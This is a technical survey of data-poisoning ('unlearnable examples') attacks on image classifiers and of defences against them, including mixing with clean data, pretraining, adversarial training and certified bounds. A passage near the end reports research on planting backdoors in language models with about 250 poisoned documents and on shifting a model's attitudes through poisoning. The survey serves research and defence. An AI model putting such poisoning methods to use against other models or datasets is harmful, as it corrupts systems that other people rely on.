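If a linear pattern is enough, the attacker shouldn't need a deep network to compute it. Perturbation-induced linearization, the 2026 method of Liu and colleagues, uses only a linear classifier that the attacker has trained on clean images. The attacker adjusts each perturbation, within a limit of 8/255, so that the classifier predicts the label from the perturbation alone but gives every label equal probability on the poisoned image. The second goal cancels what a linear model could learn from the image. The objective gives the first goal nine times the weight of the second.

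The calculation took about 40 seconds for CIFAR-10, while class-targeted adversarial poisoning took more than 11 hours. The resulting perturbations lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77%. Liu and colleagues also added perturbations from randomly chosen training images to clean test images. The poisoned model predicted the label associated with the perturbation 96.36% of the time, whatever the test image showed.

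They go further and suggest that poisons in general work by making deep networks behave like linear models. They measured this with a single-step adversarial attack, which moves every pixel value by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. A large drop in accuracy suggests linear behaviour, because on a linear model one such step does as much damage as any change of that size can. They compared a model trained on a half-poisoned training set with one trained only on clean images. A step of 1/255 lowered the poisoned model's accuracy by 44.4 percentage points and the clean model's by 28.0. All eight poisons they tested increased the drop, by between 9.6 and 25.4 points.

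This evidence is weak, because any model that relies on a faint pattern will be sensitive to faint changes, linear or not. Being linear wouldn't explain the damage either. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear classifiers trained on poisoned images still reach over 30% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. A deep network that had merely become linear should do about as well, but many poisoned ones do little better than guessing.

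### A poison that is not linearly separable

Suppose again that each perturbation has two values, u and v, which are always equal for cats, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and always opposite for dogs, (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No weighted sum au + bv can separate the two classes. If the sum is above a threshold c for both kinds of cat, then a + b > c and −a − b > c, and adding these gives c < 0. If it is below c for both kinds of dog, the same steps give c > 0, which is a contradiction. Yet a simple rule does separate them, since u − v is zero for every cat and never zero for a dog.

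Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, apply this kind of rule to whole images. They move a 3-by-3 window across the image and set the last value in the window to a weighted sum of the other eight. Each class has its own eight weights for each colour channel. The process starts from random numbers, so every image gets different noise, and it needs neither a surrogate model nor the images. A filter with the same eight weights and −1 in the last place gives exactly zero everywhere on noise from that class. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues use such filters to set the parameters of a three-layer convolutional network by hand so that it classifies the noise perfectly.

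This autoregressive poison lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.62% to 11.75% with a Euclidean norm of 1, well below the 1.74 that a pixel limit of 8/255 allows. At half that size, it still lowered accuracy to 14.28%. A random pattern for each class lowered accuracy to 18.45% at full size but left it at 93.76% at half size. Halving a perturbation doesn't make it any less linearly separable, yet the halved random pattern did almost no harm. Its effect has to outweigh the picture's, as in the cat and dog sum above. The weights in an autoregressive filter add up to zero, so flat areas of the picture contribute nothing to its output.

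Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues repeated Yu and colleagues' test with more poisons in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023). A linear classifier fitted at least 99.93% of the perturbations for ten of the poisons, but only 39.58% for the autoregressive ones, less than the 53.88% it fitted for clean images. A poison can therefore be effective without linearly separable perturbations. This result does not rule out the wider claim that the pattern must be simple for the victim's type of network.

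The test has another weakness, because the victim model is never trained on the perturbations alone. When the same researchers trained linear classifiers on only the perturbations, the fit was 100% for both adversarial poisoning and NTGA, a poison computed from a theory of very wide networks. When they used the poisoned images, the fit was 62.40% for adversarial poisoning and 31.48% for NTGA.

### Useful features in poisoned networks

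If a victim's model learned only a shortcut, its internal features should be useless for ordinary photographs. The 2023 paper tested this by saving the network after every epoch of training on poisoned images, then training a new last layer for each saved version on 5,000 clean images while keeping the earlier layers fixed. The same procedure with an untrained network, whose features are random, gave 35.97% accuracy.

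| Poison | Linear fit of the perturbations | Accuracy after ordinary training | Best accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial poisoning, class-targeted | 100% | 7.96% | 69.99% |
| Random pattern for each class | 100% | 10.03% | 66.79% |
| Autoregressive | 39.58% | 13.77% | 58.73% |
| NTGA | 100% | 40.78% | 57.12% |
| Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise | 100% | 25.75% | 43.31% |
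| Robust error-minimising noise | 100% | 26.86% | 41.02% |
| Error-minimising noise | 100% | 24.56% | 39.56% |

With adversarial poisoning, the features kept improving throughout training while accuracy fell below chance. The wrong-class explanation predicts this, because under that explanation the network learns real features but attaches the wrong labels to them, and a new last layer corrects the labels. With the random and autoregressive patterns, useful features appeared in the first few epochs, then deteriorated as the network came to rely on the noise. Error-minimising noise left features hardly better than random ones.

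The result for adversarial poisoning also holds for three other types of network, with gains of 24 to 32 points over random features. The autoregressive result varies more between networks. The gain was 23 points for a vision transformer and one point for a VGG-16, and the features were worse than random on a GoogLeNet.

This method is not a very useful way around the poison. The table uses the epoch with the best test accuracy, which a victim could not know in advance. More importantly, 5,000 clean images are enough to train a better model from scratch. In Fowl and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 reached 82.30%. The method does show that a model with low accuracy may still have learned something from the protected pictures, which matters to an owner concerned about privacy.

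### The mutual-information account

Zhu and colleagues look for a single quantity that falls with every effective poison. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(A, B) = Σ p(a, b) log( p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) )

The mutual information between two variables A and B is zero when they are independent. If A and B are the same fair coin toss, it is log 2, or about 0.69. Here A is the set of features that the victim's network computes from a clean image, and B is the set it computes from the poisoned version. The hypothesis is that a poison works by reducing the mutual information between A and B.

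Zhu and colleagues estimated mutual information for ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. It was 0.7122 with clean data, 0.6747 with random noise, 0.6400 with error-minimising noise, 0.5871 with adversarial poisoning and 0.5622 with autoregressive noise. Over ten kinds of perturbation, the rank correlation between the fall in mutual information and the fall in accuracy was 0.78, where 1 would mean an identical order. However, the ten include random noise, which does not work as a poison, and Zhu and colleagues' own poison, which they designed to lower mutual information. Without these two, the correlation drops to 0.57. A larger fall in mutual information did not always mean a larger fall in accuracy. For instance, autoregressive noise lowered mutual information more than adversarial poisoning did but left the victim model with higher accuracy.

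An experiment in which they changed mutual information directly is more convincing. They added a penalty on it to the objective for error-minimising noise. The estimated mutual information fell from 0.6400 to 0.5336, and the victim model's accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%.

Their own poison makes the features of images in the same class as similar as possible. They justify this with a theorem. If the features of each class roughly follow a bell-shaped distribution, the mutual information has an upper limit that falls as the features cluster more tightly. The argument treats another term in that limit as constant, which is reasonable for a single method of making poison but not for comparing methods. The poison works very well against ordinary training, reducing accuracy to 9.95% when changes to the images are limited to 8/255 and to 10.49% when they are limited to 4/255. JPEG compression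 restores accuracy to over 80%.

A model can have low accuracy even when the mutual information between its features for clean and poisoned pictures is high. For example, a model that called every clean cat a dog and every clean dog a cat would always be wrong, but its features for a clean picture could still predict its features for the poisoned version perfectly. Mutual information also doesn't show what the network has learned in place of the picture, and it is closer to a summary of the damage than a cause of it.

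### Which explanation fits which poison?

The damage depends as much on the victim's network as on the poison. The next table combines Zhu and colleagues' accuracy figures for three kinds of victim with the linear fits of poisoned images from the 2023 paper. LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network.

| Training images | Linear fit of the images | Two-layer network | LeNet-5 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
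| Clean | 53.94% | 56.15% | 80.68% | 94.45% |
| Error-minimising noise | 100% | 32.50% | 26.30% | 24.17% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 77.21% | 47.37% | 29.97% | 22.94% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 62.40% | 55.78% | 31.38% | 11.21% |
| Autoregressive | 53.97% | 56.75% | 73.33% | 17.41% |
| NTGA | 31.48% | 39.34% | 44.06% | 23.11% |

A linear shortcut explains error-minimising noise well, since this noise damages even the two-layer network. It also explains Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise and the poisons made with linear classifiers. Autoregressive noise fits only the broader version of the shortcut explanation. It does nothing to the two-layer network, which has no convolutional filters to detect it, and little to LeNet-5, although a convolutional network of similar depth can separate the noise perfectly with hand-set parameters. So for a poison to work, the victim's network must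 be able to represent the pattern and must also learn it in training.

For adversarial poisoning, the wrong-class account explains the relabelling result, the matching confusions and the recovered features. A shortcut alone would predict none of these, even though the perturbations are almost perfectly separable. The two-layer network was unharmed, presumably because it is too simple to use the features the attacker took from a deep network.

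Mutual information offers a general explanation of why small changes can do more harm in deep networks than in shallow ones. A linear model's features are the pixels themselves, so a small change to them can't remove much information about the picture. Deeper networks can amplify the change from layer to layer.

Robust error-minimising noise doesn't fit either main explanation well. Its perturbations are perfectly separable, but when Liu and colleagues moved them to other test pictures, the model predicted the perturbation's label only 17.97% of the time. A new last layer also recovered hardly any useful features from the network, so there is little sign that the network had learned real features with the wrong labels.

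## What happens when the victim also has clean images or a pretrained model?

Most accuracy figures for availability attacks so far come from victims who had only poisoned images and started from random parameters. Fowl and colleagues note that early attacks on simple models often altered only a small part of the training data, while recent attacks on deep networks alter all of it. Real victims may also have clean copies they scraped earlier, or a network someone else has trained.

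Suppose the victim adds m clean images uⱼ, with labels vⱼ, to the n poisoned ones. The inner problem becomes

θ*(T) minimises over θ: Σᵢ ℓ( f(T(xᵢ); θ), yᵢ ) + Σⱼ ℓ( f(uⱼ; θ), vⱼ )

and the outer problem stays the same. The poisoned fraction is n/(n + m). The attacker can influence only the first sum and usually doesn't know which images are in the second. A model that relies entirely on the poison's pattern now has a high loss on the clean images, where the pattern is missing. A large network can make both sums small by using the pattern where there is one and the picture where there isn't, and such a network may classify ordinary photographs well.

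### Harmful poison and useless images

Fowl and colleagues mixed clean images with adversarial poison at a limit of 8/255. For comparison, they trained models on the clean images alone.

| Clean share of the training set | CIFAR-10, clean images only | CIFAR-10, clean and poisoned | ImageNet, clean images only | ImageNet, clean and poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
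| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

When the same attack poisons the whole CIFAR-10 training set, a ResNet-18 trained on it reaches 6–7% accuracy. With 5,000 clean images and 45,000 poisoned ones, accuracy rises to 85.34%, so the attack no longer works if the attacker wants a model that fails on ordinary images.

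An owner may have the more modest aim of making sure nobody gains anything by taking the pictures. The right comparison is then with the victim's accuracy after training on the clean images alone. With 10% clean data, adding the 45,000 poisoned images raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points. The same images without poison would have raised it by 12.3, since a model trained on all of CIFAR-10 reached 94.56%. The poison therefore removed about three quarters of their benefit. With 80% clean data, accuracy was 93.65% with the poisoned images and 93.90% without them, so the victim would have done slightly better to leave them out.

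A quarter-point loss gains a saboteur almost nothing, but an owner can count it as a success. The two-level problem expresses only the saboteur's aim, because its outer line contains no comparison with a model trained without the poisoned images.

### The Parameter Matching Attack

In *Beyond Full Poisoning*, Yu and Sakuma (2025) tried to seriously harm the model of a victim who also has clean images. They found that extending older two-level methods to the mixed training set wasn't enough. They suggest this is because the two levels conflict when the victim also trains on clean images.

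In the Parameter Matching Attack, the attacker first trains a destination model on clean images together with the owner's images under random wrong labels. The attacker then looks for perturbations to the owner's images that, with the correct labels, lead the victim's training to nearly the same parameters.

To avoid a full training run for every update, the algorithm trains a surrogate and the destination model side by side. After each training step, it adjusts the perturbations to reduce

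‖b′ − a′‖² / ‖b′ − b‖²

where a′ is the surrogate's new parameters, and b and b′ are the destination model's parameters before and after the step. The denominator keeps the measure useful late in training, when the steps become small. The method resembles gradient matching, but it follows a whole training run instead of using one fixed model. It doesn't remove the conflict, because the victim's finished model still has to fit the clean images. What it offers is a target that a model trained on such a mixture could plausibly reach.

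The owner also needs some clean images to stand in for the victim's. Yu and Sakuma tested an owner who knew the victim's clean images and one who had only other images from the same source. The table gives the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for different poisoned fractions. The pixel limit was 25/255 for every method except CUDA, which has none.

| Poison | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
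| Error-minimising noise | 91.9% | 90.1% | 90.9% | 19.2% |
| Adversarial poisoning, class-targeted | 91.9% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 8.2% |
| Autoregressive noise | 93.2% | 91.8% | 88.4% | 11.8% |
| CUDA | 92.7% | 91.6% | 88.6% | 18.5% |
| Parameter matching, victim's clean images known | 71.5% | 63.8% | 57.8% | 14.8% |
| Parameter matching, victim's clean images unknown | 72.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 19.4% |

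Yu and Sakuma compare these figures with the 94.1% that a ResNet-18 reached on a fully clean training set, but they don't report the victim's accuracy when trained on the clean share alone. Fowl and colleagues report 87.90% for a clean fifth of CIFAR-10, which is a rough substitute because the training recipes differ. Against that baseline, the older poisons at 80% did little more than make the poisoned images useless, while parameter matching lowered the victim's accuracy by about 30 points. Whether the attacker knew the victim's images made little difference.

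The large pixel limit is a serious weakness. With 80% of the images poisoned, the victim's accuracy was 90.9% at 8/255, 78.0% at 16/255 and 60.2% at 25/255. Yu and Sakuma describe the perturbations as imperceptible, but that is hard to accept at 25/255 because most viewers in the face-photograph study could spot changes of 16/255.

The attack also needs a large poisoned fraction. When 20% of the training set was poisoned, accuracy was still 88.4%. Yu and Sakuma reply that to get the fraction below 40%, a victim would need more clean images than protected ones, and could then do without the protected ones. That is a fair answer for the owner of a large collection, but it doesn't help a photographer whose pictures make up a thousandth of somebody's training set.

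Common defences did little. When 80% of the images were poisoned and the owner didn't know the victim's clean images, adversarial training raised accuracy only from 60.2% to 63.4%, and orthogonal projection lowered it to 47.2%. A much simpler check worked every time. The victim trains a separate model on each source of images and drops the poisoned source, whose model does far worse than the others on clean test images. Yu and Sakuma point out that the owner still benefits, because the victim no longer uses the pictures, so the attack is again only making images useless. The check requires clean test images and a record of where each picture came from.

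### Starting from a pretrained network

Fine-tuning a pretrained network means continuing its training on new images. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The next table compares the results on poisoned CIFAR-10 images with those of a network trained from random parameters. It includes two methods not yet described: Transferable Unlearnable Examples, from 2023, and a 2024 method that trains a generator by treating poisoning as a game between a leader and a follower.

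| Poison (limit 8/255) | Random start | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10% |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| Game-based generator | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| BAIT (Li and colleagues) | 10.18% | 14.40% |

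Pretraining almost completely cancelled one of these poisons and greatly weakened three more. The fine-tuning recipe wasn't strong, since a ResNet-18 usually reaches about 94% on clean CIFAR-10 from a random start. A victim with a better recipe might recover more.

When Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, accuracy on the poisoned data fell steadily. They also found that, during training on data with error-minimising noise, the parameters of a randomly initialised network hardly moved, while those of a pretrained network moved about as far as they did on clean data. Their explanation is that a pretrained network already has features that connect what a picture shows with its label, so it doesn't need the shortcut. This fits the earlier account of error-minimising noise, which relies on the network not yet having learned about pictures.

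Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, studied victims who freeze some pretrained layers and train the rest. A ResNet-18 has four blocks of layers. With autoregressive noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 13.91% for a network trained from random weights, 12.41% for a pretrained network with its last two blocks frozen, and 79.27% for one with its first two blocks frozen. Error-minimising noise gave 18.47%, 43.15% and 64.93%, in the same order. The pretrained networks differ from the randomly initialised one in both their initial weights and the freezing. Li and colleagues froze nothing in their main tests, so their results show that pretrained weights can have a large effect without freezing.

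Wang and colleagues call their explanation semantic filtering. They measured how much a perturbation δ changes the output Φ of a layer, relative to the size of that output:

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖Φ(x)‖

In networks trained from scratch on poisoned images, this ratio grew from layer to layer. In pretrained networks with frozen early layers it stayed small, so the layers still learning received little of the perturbation. Wang and colleagues attribute this to spatial frequency. Most of the energy in photographs is in slow changes across the image, and the pretrained early layers respond mainly to these. The perturbations have relatively more energy in fine detail.

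To test the idea, they pretrained networks with extra classifiers attached to the early layers, which forces those layers to pick out what matters for the label. As they gave these classifiers more weight, accuracy on images with error-minimising noise rose from 66.47% to 80.57%. This supports the claim that the early layers filter out the poison. It is weaker evidence for the frequency account, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that error-minimising noise consists largely of colour tints that vary little across the picture.

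### Two remedies from 2026

The data owner can respond by making the poison with a pretrained surrogate. Li and colleagues tried this with three older methods, and it helped only one of them much. The victim's accuracy fell from 74.46% to 56.08% with robust error-minimising noise, but only from 61.82% to 59.84% with ordinary error-minimising noise. Wang and colleagues reduced accuracy to 28.19% when the surrogate and the victim started from identical weights. Accuracy was 45% or more when the two started from different pretrained weights, and an owner rarely knows which weights a victim will choose.

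BAIT, Li and colleagues' remedy, trains each class's perturbation to override what a picture shows. It aims for wrong labels in three stages of increasing difficulty, starting with the class that the surrogate most easily confuses with the right one, then moving to random classes and finally to the least similar class. Using all three stages instead of only the first lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 23.68% to 14.40%. On CIFAR-100, BAIT lowered a pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy from 55.73% to 20.77%. It also worked when the victim's network had been pretrained on CIFAR-100 instead of ImageNet, leaving 20.58% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Very strong JPEG compression defeated it, restoring accuracy to 68.08%, compared with 73.95% for clean images under the same compression. BAIT gives all images of a class the same perturbation, which probably makes the poisoned dataset easy for a program to detect.

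Wang and colleagues' remedy, Shallow Semantic Camouflage, adds a penalty on the surrogate to error minimisation. The penalty pushes the surrogate's early layers to produce nearly the same statistics on poisoned images as a frozen pretrained network's early layers produce on the clean originals. These statistics measure which pairs of channels tend to be active together. The perturbations must then lower the loss of a surrogate whose early layers behave like pretrained ones, so patterns that such layers would filter out do little to lower that loss.

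This poison held a ResNet-18 with ImageNet weights and frozen early layers to 32.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.88% for the best of seven older methods. Average accuracy over three datasets and four types of network was 32.06%, against 45.95% for the best older method. That is a clear improvement, although a model with 33% accuracy on ten classes has still learned something from the protected pictures.

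These results don't show which remedy is better, because BAIT's 14.40% comes from a victim who trained every layer, and that choice makes a large difference to accuracy. With the game-based generator, accuracy was 23.17% in Li and colleagues' test but 55.29% in Wang and colleagues' test, which used frozen layers.

Li and colleagues also gave the pretrained victim some clean images. With 10% of CIFAR-10 left clean, accuracy with BAIT rose from 14.40% to 71.88%. The clean tenth alone gave 67.57%, and an entirely clean dataset gave 84.10%, so the poisoned images added about a quarter of the accuracy they would have added if clean, much as in Fowl and colleagues' experiment. With error-minimising noise, the victim reached 77.28%, so the "unlearnable" images added more than half. A method that withstands pretraining therefore still can't do much harm once the victim has a modest number of clean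 images.

### A share or a number?

These experiments all measure the attacker's budget as a share of the training set. Whether that is the right unit depends on how clean data affect the attack.

Suppose a model learns a single number, the average of its training data, and every clean value is 0 and every poisoned value is 1. If the poisoned fraction is r, the model learns r. Its squared error on clean data is r², so doubling the fraction quadruples the error. The error depends only on the fraction, so a hundred poisoned values among a thousand cause the same error as ten thousand among a hundred thousand.

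Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, prove that this square law is typical of smooth problems. A small share r of poisoned data moves the trained parameters by about −rH⁻¹g, where H is the Hessian of the clean training loss and g is the gradient of the poisoned loss minus that of the clean loss. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so this shift raises it by an amount proportional to r².

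Their own measurements don't follow this law. They trained language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included a controlled share of gibberish or French translations, and compared them with clean models. The damage to the models' predictions of clean text grew approximately as a power of r, but the exponent was generally not a whole number and changed with training time and model size.

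To explain how such powers can arise, Halder and colleagues solve a regression problem in which each example carries information about only one parameter and a few examples are far larger than the rest. The probability that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q). The learner limits the influence of large examples with a cap c. A high cap preserves more of the clean signal, but it also gives each poisoned example more influence. The damage is approximately

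few examples per parameter: K c^(−q) + C r c²

many examples per parameter: ( A c^(−(q−1)) + B r c )²

where A, B, C and K are constants. The best cap balances the two terms in each line, so the damage grows as r^(q/(q+2)) in the first case and as r^(2−2/q) in the second. For q = 2, the powers are 1/2 and 1. Cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth then reduces the damage to a tenth when data are scarce, and to a hundredth when they are plentiful.

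When data are scarce, each parameter depends on a handful of clean examples, so a single poisoned one can pull it far off. The poisoned share determines how many parameters this happens to. When data are plentiful, every parameter receives some poison, but the clean examples dilute it. The number of poisoned examples matters in this theory because the average parameter receives that number divided by the number of parameters. But if the attacker adds a fixed number and the victim keeps collecting clean data, r shrinks and the damage disappears. The regression is far simpler than a deep network, its poison follows a fixed rule instead of being optimised, and applying the theory to language models requires further assumptions. For attacks on overall accuracy, the theory's conclusion still agrees with the mixing experiments.

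Studies of other attacks on language models differ on whether success depends on the number of poisoned samples or their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an attack that changes a model's attitude to a person or country, and reports that 2,000 poisoned samples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000. A reader's comment on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post by Draganov, Dur and colleagues, plausibly suggests that clean data counteract a broad change in behaviour but hardly affect the response to a rare trigger, because the trigger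 never appears in them.

The same reasoning applies to images. Clean digits almost never have a white square in the corner, so training on them does little to remove a backdoor triggered by that square. Targeted attacks, like backdoor attacks, need to poison only a small fraction of the training set. An availability attacker, by contrast, has to make the model fail on the same kind of images that it learns to recognise from the clean data.

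For an owner who wants to protect particular people or subjects, the share of altered images within a class can matter more than their share of the whole dataset. Fowl and colleagues tested this on face recognition by altering only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect. The model's accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%.

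## What can be proved about the worst possible damage?

If a poison lowers a model's accuracy to 20%, the worst poison in the feasible set must lower it at least that far. A successful attack therefore gives a lower bound on the worst possible damage, but a failed attack gives no upper bound, because another poison within the same limits might succeed. In the 2021 comparison by Fowl and colleagues, adversarial poisoning lowered accuracy by about 78 percentage points more than TensorClog did within the same pixel limit, and a victim who had tested only TensorClog would have missed that additional damage.

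An upper bound is a level of damage that no poison in the feasible set can exceed. For the two-point regression, a simple one comes from bounding the trained parameter, w = (x₁ + 2x₂)/(x₁² + x₂²). Over the attacker's square, the numerator is at most 5.6 and the denominator at least 3.88, so w is at most 1.44. Similarly, w is at least 0.70. The squared error at the validation point is therefore at most 2.25 × 0.44², or about 0.44. This bound is valid but eleven times the true maximum of 0.040, because no single poison can make the numerator largest and the denominator smallest at the same time. The attacker's search that got stuck at 0.026 gave only a lower bound on that maximum.

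A method is sound if every guarantee it produces is true, and complete if it can also find every true guarantee. The calculation with the fraction is sound but not complete.

### Linear models behind a filter

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) computes approximate upper bounds on the damage to a linear classifier trained on filtered data. The attacker adds rn poisoned examples to n clean ones. The victim discards every example outside a region F and trains on the rest.

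Let θ̂ be the parameters the victim ends up with, and θ any other parameters. With all sums divided by n,

clean loss of θ̂ ≤ total loss of θ̂ ≤ total loss of θ ≤ clean loss of θ + r × (highest loss of θ on any example in F)

Losses are never negative, so the trained model's clean loss is at most its total loss, which includes the poisoned examples. Training minimises the total loss, so the trained model's total loss is at most that of any other model θ. The total loss of θ is at most its clean loss plus the amount of poison, as a fraction of the clean data, times its largest loss on any example in F, the set of examples that pass the filter. This bound doesn't depend on which poisoned examples the attacker chooses, so it holds for every attack. For example, if some θ has a clean loss of 0.02 and a loss of at most 0.2 on every example in F, then adding 30% poison can't raise the trained model's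 clean loss above 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08.

To find a good θ, the algorithm repeatedly picks the example in F with the highest loss and adjusts θ to reduce the upper bound. The examples it picks form an attack, which gives a lower bound. If the loss is convex, the gap between the two bounds on the total loss shrinks to zero as the number of poisoned examples grows.

Steinhardt and colleagues tested a filter that removes examples too far from the average of their class. They first assumed that the victim knew the true averages. With 30% poison, they certified an error of at most 7% for an SVM that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, and at most 10% for one that separates dogs from fish. None of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4%. The same kind of filter worked much less well for film reviews, where 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. Koh and colleagues later raised it to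 29% with the same amount of poison, although against different filters.

No real victim knows the true averages. When the filter instead used averages that the poison could shift, 30% poison raised the error on the digits from 1% to 40%. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that the digits were safe with at most 5% poison.

The certificates are approximate because they use the loss on clean training data in place of the test loss, and assume that the filter doesn't remove clean examples that matter. Computing them requires the clean data, so they are useful for assessing a filter before deployment but not for checking a suspect dataset. They don't cover deep networks, whose loss isn't convex, or attackers who alter existing examples.

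Voting can provide certificates for deep networks. Sosnin and colleagues mention defences that split the training set into separate parts and train a model on each. If 60 of 100 models vote "cat" and 40 vote "dog", an attacker who alters nine images can change at most nine votes, so "cat" still wins by at least 51 to 49. But this guarantee gives no protection when an owner has altered every image, as in most availability attacks on deep networks.

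### Training written as constraints

Exact answers are hard to compute even for linear classifiers. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who changes training labels so that the model misclassifies one chosen test point. They prove that finding how much poisoning a dataset can withstand is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time limited by a fixed power of the problem's size. They therefore compute lower and upper bounds on the amount of poisoning.

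Sosnin and colleagues find the exact worst case for very small problems. They write the attack, the training and the test as one mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers can find the best solution to such a program and prove that no better one exists.

The encoding starts with the data. Each training example i gets a switch sᵢ, which is 1 if the attacker changes the example and 0 otherwise. The constraints

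xᵢ − εsᵢ ≤ x̃ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + εsᵢ and Σᵢ sᵢ ≤ n

keep the training input x̃ᵢ equal to the original when the switch is off and within ε of it when the switch is on, with at most n switches on. Similar constraints let the attacker flip labels.

Next come the training steps. For a linear model, each prediction is w·x̃ᵢ + b. The solver has to choose x̃ᵢ, and w depends on the poison too, so the constraint contains products of unknowns. The hinge loss is the larger of 0 and a number r that depends on the prediction. Another switch, h, handles its kink:

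r ≤ loss ≤ r − L(1 − h) and 0 ≤ loss ≤ Uh

where L and U are lower and upper limits on r that the program computes beforehand. If h is 1, the constraints force the loss to equal r. If h is 0, they force it to be zero. The same switch determines the gradient, and an ordinary equation gives the updated parameters:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α × (average gradient over the batch at step t)

The program contains a copy of these constraints for every training step, and the parameters from each step are inputs to the next. One more switch for each test example records which class the final model predicts. The objective is the number of wrong predictions.

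Mei and Zhu's method replaced the training process with the condition that the loss is flat when training ends, which suits only convex losses. Sosnin and colleagues encode the training steps themselves, so they don't need to assume that training converges or has a single solution. But each certificate covers only one set of starting parameters and one order of the data, so a victim who trains with a different random seed needs a new one.

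Any setting of the variables that satisfies the constraints is a working attack, so its damage is a lower bound on the worst possible damage. To find an upper bound, the solver relaxes the problem, for instance by letting on/off variables take values in between. This gives the attacker extra options, so the relaxed maximum is at least as high as the true one. The solver then splits the problem into cases, such as "example 12 is poisoned" and "example 12 is clean", and bounds each one separately. It discards cases whose upper bound is below the damage of an attack already found. When the overall upper and lower bounds meet, they equal the worst possible damage. If the solver runs out of time first, the upper bound is still valid.

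The experiments used a single linear layer and three small datasets:

| Dataset | Training examples | Test examples | Input features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements, two classes) | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Diabetes (regression) | 320 | 89 | 10 |
| Halfmoons (artificial, two classes) | 100 | 40 | 2, expanded to 9 |

On Iris, the model trained for 16 steps (four epochs in batches of 20), compared with 80,000 for the victim in *MetaPoison*. Given one hour per problem, the solver could prove that a label-flipping attack on Halfmoons was optimal only for five or fewer flips. There are already about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100. For six or more flips, the solver produced valid upper bounds on the damage, but these might be higher than the true worst case.

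The exact method can also find attacks that a formula based on the finished model would miss. On the diabetes data, an attacker who changed 50 of the 320 target values by up to 0.5 made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling.

Larger models need sound but incomplete methods. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) tracks a range of possible parameters through each training step, much as the bound on the fraction tracked ranges for its numerator and denominator. The ranges can widen at every step. In all of Sosnin and colleagues' experiments, existing methods of this kind certified only that accuracy would be at least 0%, which is true of any model. They attribute this to their datasets being smaller than those in the earlier work, which gives each example more influence on the model.

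### Adversarial training as an upper bound

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, found a bound that applies to any classifier, including a deep network. It relies on a simple fact: if the poison changes each pixel value by at most ε, the clean image is also within ε of the poisoned one. A victim who trains against every alteration of size ε has therefore trained against the alteration that restores the clean image. For any parameters θ,

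(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ ) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ [ maximum over α of ℓ( f(T(xᵢ) + α; θ), yᵢ ) ]

where no value in α exceeds ε in size. The left side is the loss on the clean originals, which the victim never sees. The right side is the adversarial loss on the poisoned images, which the victim can minimise. Tao and colleagues state the result for whole distributions of images, and it holds for other measures of distance too.

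The inequality always holds, but it is useful only if the adversarial loss is low. A poison that keeps this loss high can still do damage. Low loss on the training images also has to carry over to new ones. The victim can only approximate the maximum, usually with a few gradient steps, and may miss the worst alteration. The measured adversarial loss can then be lower than the right-hand side, so it isn't a guaranteed bound. Tao and colleagues suggest certified training methods as a possible improvement.

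In Fowl and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on poisoned CIFAR-10 to 83.01%, compared with 94.56% for ordinary training on clean data. Most of this 11.55-point gap probably comes from adversarial training itself, which also lowers accuracy on clean data. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, with a limit of 8/255, adversarial training gave 85.18% on clean data and between 82.84% and 86.74% on six kinds of poisoned data. Ordinary training on the poisoned data gave between 9.40% and 61.35%. Training with random noise instead of the worst alteration barely helped against most of the poisons.

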